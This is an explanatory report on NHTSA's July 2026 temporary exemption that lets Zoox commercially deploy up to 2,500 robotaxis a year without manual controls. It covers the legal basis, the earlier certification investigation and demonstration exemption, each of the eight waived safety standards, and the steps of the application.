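# NHTSA's July 2026 exemption for Zoox robotaxis: legal basis, conditions and the 2,500-vehicle annual limit

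## Federal vehicle safety standards and why Zoox needed an exemption

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces US safety standards for motor vehicles. On 30 July 2026, it announced that Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, may commercially deploy up to 2,500 of its vehicles a year even though they do not meet all of those standards. The temporary exemption covers parts of eight standards and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). It is the first US approval for paid rides in a robotaxi with no human controls, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis* (2026).

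Nobody inside the Zoox vehicle can drive it by hand. It has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, and it lacks conventional windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors and a speedometer, as Zoox (2025) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that replaces the human driver, uses cameras, radar and laser-based sensors that cover every direction out to 200 meters. The vehicle seats four passengers in two rows that face each other. It is electric, can travel with either end in front, and steers with all four wheels.

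Zoox owns these vehicles rather than selling them, and it handles maintenance, routing, remote guidance and customer support itself. Zoox (2022) presented this arrangement to NHTSA as a safety advantage because the company could deal with a problem across the whole fleet at once. Customers request rides through an app. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reported that before the July 2026 decision, Zoox had offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and that the company put its total at more than half a million riders.

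### Self-certification and the ban on non-compliant vehicles

The rules at issue are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a numbered set that covers everything from brakes to window glass. NHTSA issues them under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), now chapter 301 of title 49 of the US Code.

Under a system known as self-certification, the manufacturer decides whether a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label declaring that it does. NHTSA does not approve the vehicle before it goes on the road, and the manufacturer need not send the agency any test reports. The manufacturer can base its decision on physical tests, computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgment, and its tests need not follow NHTSA's procedures, as Zoox pointed out when it set out the legal framework. NHTSA can later test a certified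 vehicle or open an investigation.

Section 30112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from making a vehicle for sale, selling it, offering it for sale, importing it or introducing it into interstate commerce unless it meets the applicable standards and is certified as meeting them. Because the ban covers introducing a vehicle into interstate commerce, it applies even to a robotaxi company that keeps all its cars and sells only rides. Zoox accepted this in 2022, when it certified its vehicle and attached the certification label, although it had no dealer or buyer to certify anything to.

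Zoox does not qualify for the testing exception in Section 30112. The exception lets a manufacturer put non-compliant vehicles on the road solely for testing or evaluation if it agrees not to sell them afterwards. Congress limited it to companies that had already made and distributed certified vehicles in the United States before the exception became law on 4 December 2015. Established carmakers meet this condition, but Zoox was founded in 2014 and first showed its vehicle to the public in December 2020.

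NHTSA can grant exemptions under two sections of the law, using powers delegated by the Secretary of Transportation. The first is section 30113, which NHTSA implements through its regulations at 49 CFR part 555. An exemption under this section, known as a Part 555 exemption, releases a vehicle from particular standards for a limited time and can permit sale or commercial use. Zoox received one in July 2026. Before granting a Part 555 exemption, NHTSA must publish the application for public comment and make certain findings. For Zoox, these included a finding that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

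The other route is section 30114, the U.S. Code's *Special exemptions* provision. It lets NHTSA exempt a vehicle from the section 30112 ban itself, on terms the agency considers necessary, for "research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show, or display". It requires no comment period and no finding about equivalent safety. This route is much quicker, but the exemption has to serve one of the listed purposes.

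For years, companies building their vehicles in the United States could not use this second route, because NHTSA applied it only to imported vehicles. That limit stemmed from the history of the statute's wording. From 2016 through 2024, the agency exempted 347 imported vehicles with automated driving systems for 295 projects in 31 states (NHTSA, 2025). In April 2025, it opened its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which handles these requests, to domestically built vehicles. The agency reasoned that section 30114 does not restrict where a vehicle comes from, and that NHTSA can decide individual requests under that section without first writing regulations.

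### Zoox's claim of full compliance

In 2022, Zoox had few ways to get its vehicle onto public roads. It could have added human controls, like those in the ordinary road-legal cars that its rival Waymo modifies. It could have applied for an exemption under section 30113, but NHTSA had never granted one for an autonomous passenger vehicle. Zoox instead maintained that its vehicle already complied with federal safety standards. It certified the vehicle on 30 June and announced the certification in July.

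NHTSA was skeptical from the start. On 6 September 2022 it sent the company a list of twenty questions to answer under oath, with civil penalties of up to $24,423 a day for failing to respond fully. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* began with a reminder that no one may certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. Some of the questions were basic. Federal regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", so NHTSA asked whether the vehicle had a driver and, if it did, who or what that was. It asked how Zoox had decided which end of a bidirectional vehicle was the front. It also asked about windshield wipers, quoting a public remark by the company that "Zoox isn't a car" and so did not have a car's problem with rain. (For the purposes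 of certification, Zoox had classified the vehicle as a passenger car.)

The most difficult question for Zoox concerned the brake pedal. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA said that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a brake pedal to FMVSS No. 135, the standard for light vehicle brakes. Zoox objected in a public comment the following month. In March 2022 the agency revised its occupant protection standards to account for vehicles without manual controls, but added that other standards would probably also have to change before a company could build vehicles for sale that only an ADS can drive without a Part 555 exemption. Zoox certified its vehicle three months later, knowing that NHTSA disagreed with it at least about the pedal.

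Zoox defended its decision in a letter of 7 November 2022. It argued that NHTSA should not read the standards as requiring a particular design, because the Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance. It cited earlier cases in which the agency had interpreted old wording flexibly to fit new technology. In 1999, NHTSA had accepted a hybrid car's automatic start-stop system that did not fit the literal text of the transmission standard. In 2016, it had read a requirement for the brake "to be depressed" as allowing the vehicle, rather than a foot, to apply the brake. Zoox also said it had assessed twenty standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written and four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it had developed its own procedures for applying the controls.

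Zoox and NHTSA both relied on the same December 2020 notice. Zoox quoted a passage in which NHTSA accepted that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may certify a vehicle even when the agency cannot run the exact test in the standard. That concession helps a company whose vehicle has no pedal for a test driver to press, but it covers only tests. NHTSA argued that FMVSS No. 135 requires a particular piece of equipment, and that a vehicle can stop as quickly as the standard requires without having it. Zoox's best answer was the 1999 and 2016 precedents, which show NHTSA putting the purpose of a rule ahead of its wording, but NHTSA did not think they allowed a manufacturer to leave out the equipment altogether.

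### Investigation AQ23001 and the inspection

On 3 March 2023, NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ23001), a formal investigation into how Zoox had certified its vehicle. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the opening summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, the agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on its own test procedures, or on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply to such an unusual vehicle. The investigation covered one vehicle when it opened and 64 when it closed.

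In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas. That December the agency sent Zoox a report listing "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post obtained it through records requests to state regulators. The Post's article, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), named five of the problems: the vehicle had no brake pedal, rear-view mirrors, windshield wipers or defogger, and its windshields were not of the required type of glass. The standards that NHTSA waived in 2026 cover all five subjects.

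Zoox needed the July 2026 exemption for equipment a human driver would use, other than the steering wheel, and for a few items that have little to do with driving. News coverage tends to describe the exemption as permission to leave out the steering wheel, but NHTSA's 2022 changes to its standards had already removed the need for an exemption on that point.

The glass belongs in that last group. Zoox told the Post that its discussions with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake pedal, "equipment that makes sense for vehicles with human drivers" but not for its own. That argument is reasonable for mirrors but not for the windshield, since the wrong glass could hurt passengers in a crash whoever or whatever is driving. The company's statement did not mention the glass. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought the mistake raised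 the possibility of other faults that only crash tests would reveal. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law who studies autonomous vehicles, said the findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and had no bearing on how well the ADS could handle traffic.

They did put Zoox in an awkward legal position. Under NHTSA's procedures, documenting apparent noncompliances can be a step towards a recall. California also requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley told the Post he did not see how the state could keep letting Zoox test without a federal exemption.

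### The demonstration exemption of August 2025

Zoox requested an exemption on 5 June 2025, about six weeks after NHTSA opened the section 30114 route to American-built vehicles. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company maintained that it had certified its vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS". It acknowledged that NHTSA read the standards differently and said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter". In a footnote, it added that NHTSA could still settle the question by reinterpreting the standards, though it understood the agency to regard an exemption as the only way. Zoox also said it expected to keep its robotaxis on the road while NHTSA considered the request, and that it expected a grant to fully resolve the concerns behind AQ23001.

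The request covered vehicles of model years 2024 and 2026. Zoox proposed to carry invited riders first in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Austin and Miami would follow.

NHTSA granted the request on 4 August 2025, two months after receiving it. This was the first exemption the agency had given to American-built vehicles under the program. It applied only to the individual vehicles on an attached list, which NHTSA has withheld as confidential business information. Zoox would have to ask again for any further vehicle, even one of the same model. The exemption was valid for one year, to 4 August 2026, and NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke it at its discretion.

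The exemption came with 28 conditions. Zoox could use only specified roads, at no more than 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in Clark County. Austin and Miami were not included. Zoox could not run the vehicles in heavy rain, snow or heavy fog, or in winds above 25 mph. Whenever they operated, a trained remote assistant had to be on duty, ready to make any of them stop or pull over. Zoox could have no more than 50 on the road at once until it had filed a report on a full month of operation, supplied some further performance data and met NHTSA to discuss the results. It had to notify the agency of a crash or an injury within one business day, and of lesser events, such as a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, within five.

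Another condition required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied with all applicable FMVSS, including its 2022 certification, and to display labels inside and outside warning people that the vehicles were exempt from some of the standards. In December 2024, the same month as the critical inspection report, Zoox had told the California Public Utilities Commission that the robotaxi was "certified to all applicable" federal standards. Ten days after the exemption, it sent the commission a revised letter to reflect "the change in Zoox's FMVSS certification status".

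NHTSA closed AQ23001 on the same day it granted the exemption. The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), gives the exemption as the reason for closing the case and calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for having certified its vehicles rather than seeking an exemption. The exemption covered every vehicle under investigation except certain 2023 models, which Zoox had taken off public roads. NHTSA announced no penalty and made no final decision on whether the certification had been lawful, so the noncompliances its inspectors found remain "apparent." Zoox had asked for this resolution, which let NHTSA get the labels removed without having to defend its reading of the standards in court.

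### Why the first exemption did not allow fares

The second condition had the greatest effect on Zoox's business. It prohibited Zoox from using the vehicles to provide transportation services on public roads "in exchange for revenue-generating fares". NHTSA's examples were fares "retained by Zoox", subscription fees for deliveries, and delivery fees included in the price of goods. The condition also barred Zoox from selling or transferring the vehicles, except on terms NHTSA had authorized.

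In its request, Zoox said that it would receive no revenue directly from customer fares through its app during the demonstration, but it also noted that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity. It pointed out that NHTSA had proposed in January 2025 that it could allow "some types of commercial operations" under such exemptions, provided that these did not undermine the exemption's public purpose. Zoox seems to have been right about the text of the statute. NHTSA chose to bar fares, although section 30114 did not require it to.

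In principle, then, NHTSA could have relaxed the condition and let Zoox charge its demonstration riders. But the company would still have needed separate permission for each additional vehicle, and a permanent taxi business with thousands of cars is hard to describe as a demonstration. Section 30113 was the better fit because an exemption under it can cover vehicles not yet built and can allow their sale or commercial deployment. Zoox applied for this second exemption on 22 August 2025, eighteen days after receiving the first. According to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), the notice that opened the application to public comment, the company requested a two-year exemption for no more than 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period.

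## The eight standards waived and what they assume about a driver

Zoox asked for relief from parts of eight safety standards. In the official summary of the grant, NHTSA (2026) exempts the vehicle from "certain requirements" in Nos. 103 (windshield defrosting and defogging), 104 (windshield wiping and washing), 108 (lamps), 111 (rear visibility), 135 (light vehicle brakes), 201 (interior impact), 205 (glazing, or window glass) and 208 (crash protection). Zoox must still meet the rest of those standards and every other standard that applies to a passenger car.

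Such exemptions can be narrow, as was the one NHTSA granted in 2020 for Nuro's R2X, a small delivery vehicle designed to carry goods and no people. NHTSA waived three requirements of FMVSS No. 500, the standard for low-speed vehicles, and identified each by clause number. They covered the mirrors, the windshield, and how long the backup camera's picture may stay on the screen. NHTSA also excused Nuro from some backup-camera test procedures in FMVSS No. 111 that were impossible to carry out on a vehicle of that shape.

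The summary of the Zoox grant lists the standards waived without specifying clauses, but other records show where the vehicle departs from the standards. NHTSA's 2022 questions to Zoox cite several clauses by number, and the March 2026 notice of the application gives the brake pedal as an example. The account of NHTSA's 2024 inspection covers the defogger and the glass. The evidence for Nos. 201 and 208 is weaker, consisting of a label that Zoox submitted and a line in NHTSA's plans for rewriting its standards. The grant notice itself (91 FR 48494) contains the binding wording, and the waiver could be narrower or wider than the requirements described below.

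Some of these requirements cover controls the driver operates, and others cover keeping the driver's view clear. A few cover parts or labels that go near a conventional front seat.

| Standard | Requirement at issue | What it depends on | In the Zoox vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | A windshield defrosting and defogging system | A driver looking through the windshield | No defogger; the ADS relies on sensors |
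| 104 | A power-driven windshield wiping system (S4.1) | A driver looking through the windshield | No wipers; the sensors must stay clear instead |
| 108 | Turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and by hand (S9.1.1) | A driver's hands | No steering wheel; the ADS does the signaling |
| 111 | Mirrors and a rearview image (S5) | A driver looking behind | No mirrors; sensors cover every direction |
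| 135 | A pedal for the service brakes | A driver's foot | No pedal; the ADS applies the brakes |
| 201 | Probably the sun visors | An occupant in a front seat, facing the windshield | Two rows of seats that face each other |
| 205 | The type of glass in the windshield | A driver's view, but also the safety of people inside | Windshields of a different type of glass |
| 208 | Probably the airbag warning labels | A front seat with a sun visor above it | A horseshoe-shaped airbag and a label that Zoox submitted for review |

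### The brake pedal and the turn signal

The clearest case is the brake pedal. FMVSS No. 135 explicitly requires a foot control for the service brakes (the main brakes, as opposed to the parking brake), but Zoox designed its vehicle so that no human would ever drive it. NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) uses this conflict to illustrate why Zoox could not certify the vehicle.

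Most of No. 135 concerns how well a car stops. For example, a car traveling at 100 km/h (62 mph) with cold brakes has to stop within 70 meters. The tests also require the driver to press the pedal with a force between 65 and 500 newtons. The limit ensures that an ordinary person can stop the car without unusual strength, which is not a concern when no person presses the pedal. The stopping distance matters as much as before, and it still applies when the pedal requirement is waived.

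Zoox's vehicle brakes on a command from the ADS. In its 2022 letter to NHTSA, Zoox said the vehicle's independent braking and active suspension systems shortened its stopping distances by improving tire traction and weight distribution. It also said it had built in redundancy so the vehicle could keep operating safely if certain systems failed. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview published by Carrier Management (2026) that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". This judgment is part of the agency's wider safety finding.

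People can still move the vehicle manually, but only from outside it. Under the 2025 demonstration exemption, NHTSA required that staff be able to take control of a vehicle and move it to a safe place, in automated or manual mode. It allowed remote driving only for recovery, repositioning and other short jobs in the field, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation". A staff member doing this is not an occupant, so they are not a driver in the federal sense and would have no use for a pedal on the cabin floor.

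The turn signal raises a smaller version of the same problem. Clause S9.1.1 of FMVSS No. 108 requires a signal that switches itself off as the steering wheel returns to center and that the driver can also cancel by hand. In 2022, NHTSA asked Zoox whether its vehicle had either feature and, if not, how the company had concluded that the vehicle complied. A vehicle with no steering wheel cannot have the first feature. The clause exists because drivers forget to turn off their signals and mislead traffic behind them, but software that controls the whole turn can end the signal when the turn ends.

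FMVSS No. 108 shows why the word "portions" matters. The standard also governs the brightness, color and position of the lamps, which people outside the vehicle depend on whether or not it has a driver. It requires white headlamps at the front and red taillamps at the rear, which is harder to apply to a two-ended vehicle. NHTSA observed in 2022 that the choice of front and rear could be critical to numerous provisions. The clauses in the grant determine whether the lighting waiver covers these front and rear requirements as well as the turn signal.

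### Wipers, defroster and mirrors

Clause S4.1 of FMVSS No. 104 reads, "Each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system." It does not mention a driver, so Zoox cannot avoid it simply by pointing out that its vehicle has none. The standard does assume a driver when it specifies how much of the windshield the wipers must clear. It uses three areas of the glass, based on the range of positions that drivers' eyes occupy in a normal seat. The wipers must clear at least 80, 94 and 99 percent of these areas, with the highest figure for the smallest area. FMVSS No. 103 uses two of the same areas to test the defroster.

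Adding wipers alone would not let Zoox meaningfully satisfy these standards. The vehicle has no driver's seat, so there is no eye position from which to mark out the areas, and the wipers would improve only the passengers' view.

Rain is still a problem for the vehicle because it can obstruct the sensors. In the public remark that NHTSA quoted back to the company in 2022, Zoox also said that its vehicle has sensors "that must be clear of water and debris to function". A dirty lens could impair the ADS as much as a streaked windshield impairs a human driver. FMVSS No. 104 covers only the windshield, so it has no test for the sensors. When NHTSA waives the wiper requirement, it must therefore address wet or dirty sensors in its safety review and in the terms of the exemption. The 2025 demonstration exemption avoided the problem by keeping the vehicles off the road in bad weather.

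FMVSS No. 111 has two kinds of requirement, and NHTSA asked Zoox about both. The older kind covers mirrors of "unit magnification", which are flat mirrors that show objects at their true size. The inside mirror must give the driver a view at least 20 degrees wide that shows the road from no more than 61 meters behind the car to the horizon. The newer kind, in clauses S5.5.1 through S5.5.7, covers the backup camera image, which must show an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the car and appear within two seconds of the start of a reversing maneuver.

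The Zoox vehicle has rear-facing cameras but no driver to view their images. Zoox said in a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its AI driver "doesn't rely on this equipment to view the world". That seems right for mirrors and screens. NHTSA also asked whether the vehicle could reverse at all and, if so, when. That question was harder to settle, because a car that can leave a parking space with either end in front may seldom need to reverse in the usual sense, and the timing rules in No. 111 start when a driver selects reverse.

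Congress ordered the backup-camera rule because drivers were reversing over small children they could not see. A child behind a vehicle without a screen is still at risk. But No. 111 regulates what a person can see and relies on that person to notice the child and brake. The waiver removes a requirement that would do no good in this vehicle, where the child's safety depends on the ADS detecting the child and stopping, but No. 111 requires neither.

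### The windshield glass

Of the eight waivers, the one from FMVSS No. 205 is the least well explained by the absence of a driver. The standard is meant to reduce injuries when people strike the glass, keep windows transparent enough for drivers, and stop occupants from being thrown through the windows in a crash. Only the second purpose requires a driver. Windshield glass must pass strength tests, which protect everyone inside, as well as tests of optical quality for the driver's benefit.

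A safety argument for this waiver therefore depends on whether Zoox's glass protects passengers well enough when they hit it. This applies to both windshields because riders face both ways.

The glass is also the easiest of the eight departures to correct, because a company can fit a standard windshield to a driverless vehicle, while a brake pedal would be useless in one.

### Sun visors and airbag labels

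FMVSS No. 201 is mostly about padding. It limits how hard a head may hit the instrument panel, seat backs and other surfaces in a crash. One clause also requires a padded sun visor at each front seat next to a side of the car. The visor shades the eyes of people facing the windshield, and the padding protects their heads.

Under FMVSS No. 208, the main standard on seat belts, airbags and crash-test results, the manufacturer of a conventional car must attach an airbag warning label to the visor at each front outboard seat that has an airbag. A vehicle without visors can therefore fail to meet two standards.

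The waivers of Nos. 201 and 208 probably both concern sun visors and warning labels. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists the two standards together under "sun visors and warning labels" among those the agency plans to revise. The docket for Zoox's application also contains an appendix, dated 28 January 2026, titled "airbag label". If so, the exemption from No. 208 concerns the placement and wording of a warning, a much smaller matter than the standard's title, "Occupant crash protection", suggests.

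The usual wording would not suit this vehicle anyway. The label in an ordinary car warns that airbags can kill or seriously injure children, that the back seat is the safest place for them, and that nobody should put a rear-facing child seat in the front. In a Zoox vehicle, the back seat on one trip may be the front seat on the next. Zoox says a horseshoe-shaped airbag protects riders in both rows. The 2025 demonstration exemption barred the company from carrying children under eight and required a seat belt at every seat.

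### What the 2022 rule had already changed

Zoox would have needed exemptions from more standards if it had applied before March 2022, when NHTSA revised its occupant protection standards. NHTSA had written those standards for vehicles with a person behind a steering wheel. Crash tests required a dummy in the driver's seat, and some procedures measured from the steering controls, but a Zoox robotaxi has neither.

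NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) dealt with the problem largely through definitions. A driver's seat is now a seat with immediate access to manual driving controls, and every other seat is a passenger seat. A vehicle without such controls has no driver's seat, so the occupant on the front left counts as a passenger. NHTSA also changed "steering wheel" to "steering control", defined a driver airbag by reference to the driver's seat, and reworked directions in the test procedures that relied on a driver's seat or manual controls.

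These changes did not lower the level of protection. A manufacturer must still protect the person in the front left seat, but under the rules for passengers. It no longer needs an exemption to leave out a driver's airbag in a vehicle without a driver. The changes also help explain why Nos. 203 and 204, two standards on injuries from steering columns, are not among the eight.

The rule also covered two kinds of vehicle that people sometimes confuse with Zoox's. A dual-mode vehicle keeps its manual controls because either a person or an ADS can drive it. NHTSA also considered whether the standards on glazing, windshield mounting and windshield intrusion still had a purpose in an occupant-less vehicle, such as a delivery robot, which has nobody inside to protect. That reasoning does not apply to Zoox's glass because its vehicles carry passengers.

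Five of the eight waived standards, Nos. 103, 104, 108, 111 and 135, lie outside the occupant protection series, and the 2022 rule did not change them. As a result, a company could leave out the steering wheel without an exemption, but not the brake pedal or the mirrors. In its June 2025 request, Zoox noted that NHTSA had already recognized that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were not required, and said this "could be seen as creating ambiguity" about the remaining controls. The complaint has some merit as policy, because there is no obvious safety reason to treat a wheel and a pedal differently in a vehicle that nobody drives. It is weaker as a reading of the law, because NHTSA had amended the occupant protection standards but not yet these five.

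### Why controls, gears and stability control are not on the list

Zoox needed no exemption from several other standards that also refer to drivers, including No. 101 on controls and displays, No. 102 on transmission shift positions, and No. 126 on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. This is most likely because of how each requirement works.

FMVSS No. 101 governs the location, symbols and colors of the controls and warning lights on its list if a vehicle has them, but does not require a manufacturer to fit them. NHTSA pressed Zoox on this in 2022, citing clauses under which certain controls must be "operable by the driver" and certain warning lights visible to the driver. But a requirement to put a control within the driver's reach does not apply when the vehicle lacks that control. The wiper clause, by contrast, requires every vehicle to have the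 equipment.

Similar reasoning probably applies to No. 102, which covers the order of positions on a shift lever and a lock that prevents the engine from starting in gear. Zoox's vehicle is electric and has no shift lever. NHTSA read this standard flexibly in its 1999 letter on hybrid cars, where it conceded that the wording dated from 1968.

FMVSS No. 126 requires equipment for stability control, which software can provide without a driver. The test is the obstacle, because a machine turns the steering wheel through a set pattern. Lacking a steering wheel does not rule out compliance, however, given NHTSA's concession about tests in its December 2020 notice. That notice came ten months after the Nuro decision, which may be why Nuro received relief from test procedures that a company would not necessarily request today.

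This explanation has a weakness, because No. 126 also requires a warning light, in clear view of the driver, that comes on when stability control fails. That appears to be the same kind of requirement as the one for mirrors. The absence of a driver may not remove the duty to warn one, since NHTSA did not accept a very similar argument that Zoox made about other equipment in 2022.

Zoox itself still has to certify that the vehicle meets every requirement outside the exemption. Leaving a standard off the list of waivers does not mean that NHTSA has approved the vehicle under it.

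### NHTSA's plans to rewrite the standards

Instead of exempting a vehicle from standards that do not fit it, regulators can reinterpret or rewrite the standards. An industry group that represents Zoox asked for reinterpretation in January 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but NHTSA chose to rewrite the standards. In March 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said he had approved the agency's next round of proposed revisions (Insurance Journal, 2026).

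By 30 July 2026, the day it announced the Zoox exemption, NHTSA had proposed changes to Standards No. 102 on transmission shifting, Nos. 103 and 104 on defrosting and wiping, No. 110 on tire placards, and No. 135 on brakes. (The tire placard is the label listing recommended pressures, normally placed on the driver's side door pillar.) For Nos. 101, 108, 111, 126, 201 and 208, it had announced only that it intended to propose changes. Neither step changes what a manufacturer must do now, because NHTSA has to consider public comments and issue a final rule before a proposal becomes law.

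Of the eight waived standards, three had updates at the proposal stage in July, and NHTSA planned to update four more. No. 205, on glazing, was in neither group. NHTSA said that once it completes these updates, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". Zoox's current design would still need one unless NHTSA also changes No. 205 or Zoox fits the required type of windshield.

The brake proposal has the widest effect. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive. Tesla stands to gain most, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. Tesla began producing its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Texas in early 2026. It had never applied for an exemption from the standards that require those controls and was waiting for the rules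 to change. Zoox did apply for an exemption, and got permission to charge fares before NHTSA had finished changing the rules.

Supporters of the rewrite want standards that specify results and leave the equipment to the manufacturer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in its comment on Zoox's application that NHTSA wrote the existing standards assuming a human operator would be present and in control, and it favors performance-based standards instead. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, has likewise commented to the agency on technology-neutral regulation. This approach works well for brakes, because a standard can set a stopping distance without requiring a pedal. It is harder to apply to mirrors and wipers, because the result that matters is whether the driver notices what is around the vehicle, and no federal standard yet measures that for an ADS.

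NHTSA has also started on that problem by funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering standards body, to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Three years of work, counted from July 2026, would end in the summer of 2029, a year after the Zoox exemption expires. If NHTSA removes the old equipment requirements before those standards exist, a manufacturer could certify a vehicle with no controls without meeting any federal standard for how well it drives itself. The manufacturer would also not need the safety review or have to meet the special conditions that come with an exemption.

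## What an exemption application must prove, and how this one proceeded

Under the U.S. Code's *49 USC 30113*, NHTSA must make two findings before it grants a Part 555 exemption. It must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act. It must also find that the application meets at least one of four conditions, known as bases:

- **Economic hardship:** complying with a standard would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
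- **New safety feature:** the exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- **Low-emission vehicle:** the exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- **Equivalent overall safety:** complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles.

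An applicant that satisfies both tests still has no right to an exemption, because the statute provides only that NHTSA "may" grant one. Section 30113 does not define the public interest, but NHTSA's application guidance mentions safety, innovation, the environment, accessibility, labor and transportation efficiency as possible considerations.

### Why Zoox relied on equivalent overall safety

Zoox applied only on the basis of equivalent overall safety. The other three bases would have suited it less well, though one was probably available to it.

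The hardship basis allows an exemption of up to three years, where the others allow two. It is open to any manufacturer that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year of production, and Zoox was far below that limit. But a hardship applicant must submit three years of balance sheets and income statements, which would have been awkward for a subsidiary of Amazon. It must also estimate when its vehicles will fully comply or when it will stop making them, and Zoox had no plans to add a brake pedal. The applicant must also show a good-faith effort to comply, and NHTSA had only just closed its investigation into how Zoox certified its vehicles.

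The safety-feature basis compares a new feature with the standard it would replace. That works for a camera in place of a mirror, but a sun visor has no obvious replacement feature. The equivalent-overall-safety basis tests the whole vehicle, so an applicant can argue that strengths in one area make up for a shortfall in another.

Zoox's vehicle is electric, so it could probably have qualified for an exemption as a low-emission vehicle. The safety test for that exemption is looser, because NHTSA need only find that it would not lower safety unreasonably. However, that exemption is meant for development or field evaluation, and Zoox wanted to run a taxi business. A finding that the vehicle is as safe as an ordinary car is also more useful to a company that needs the public to ride in it.

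The equivalent-safety basis applies when compliance would prevent a manufacturer from "selling" a vehicle, which was a problem for Zoox because it keeps its vehicles. NHTSA addressed this in the grant by referring to "selling, or otherwise commercially deploying" them. This reading makes practical sense, because an operator that sells only rides is still subject to the section 30112 ban and would otherwise be unable to use this basis. But it is not the most natural reading, because section 30112 lists selling a vehicle and introducing it into interstate commerce as separate acts, while this part of section 30113 mentions only selling.

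### The evidence the regulations require

*Part 555—Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out what an application must contain. Under section 555.5, the applicant must provide routine details, such as its name, address and legal form, and identify each standard, or part of a standard, from which it wants relief. It must also say how long it wants the exemption to last and explain why granting it would serve the public interest. Anyone who knowingly submits false information faces civil and criminal penalties.

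Section 555.6(d) adds requirements for applicants that rely on equivalent overall safety. They must provide:

- a detailed description of how the vehicle differs from one that meets the standard;
- a detailed description of any standard safety features that federal rules do not require;
- the results of any tests showing that the vehicle fails the standard, and by how much;
- the results of any tests showing that its overall safety exceeds what compliance would achieve;
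- any other arguments that it is at least as safe overall;
- substantiation that compliance would prevent its sale;
- a statement of whether the manufacturer intends to comply when the exemption ends;
- a statement that it will sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in the United States in any 12-month period.

The two items on tests use the word "any", so an applicant is expected to submit whatever results exist, but the regulation does not prescribe a test, a sample size or a pass mark. An applicant can also submit "other arguments", so it can base much of its case on engineering analysis. NHTSA adopted Part 555 in 1973 and last amended this section in 1999, and nothing in the list refers to software or an automated driving system. The agency could therefore receive an application with every required item and still learn little about how well the vehicle drives.

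NHTSA has made it easy for an applicant to show that compliance would prevent the vehicle's sale. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, released with the Zoox decision, lets an applicant meet this requirement by stating that compliance would prevent the sale, discussing where the vehicle departs from the standards, and justifying its overall safety. Most of that is already in the rest of the application. A stricter reading would have caused Zoox trouble over the windshield glass, because Zoox could have replaced it. NHTSA instead considered the requirements in all eight standards together, and concluded in the summary of the grant that complying with "these requirements" would prevent the sale or deployment.

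### From filing to grant

NHTSA took 343 days, a little over eleven months, to go from application to exemption.

| Date | Step | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Zoox files its application | 0 |
| 25 September 2025 | NHTSA publishes a notice of receipt | 34 |
| 15 January 2026 | Zoox answers NHTSA's questions | 146 |
| 28 January 2026 | Date of several further appendices | 159 |
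| 3 March 2026 | Date of the public version of Zoox's confidential appendices | 193 |
| 11 March 2026 | NHTSA opens the comment period | 201 |
| 10 April 2026 | The comment period closes | 231 |
| 31 July 2026 | NHTSA publishes the grant, which takes effect the same day | 343 |

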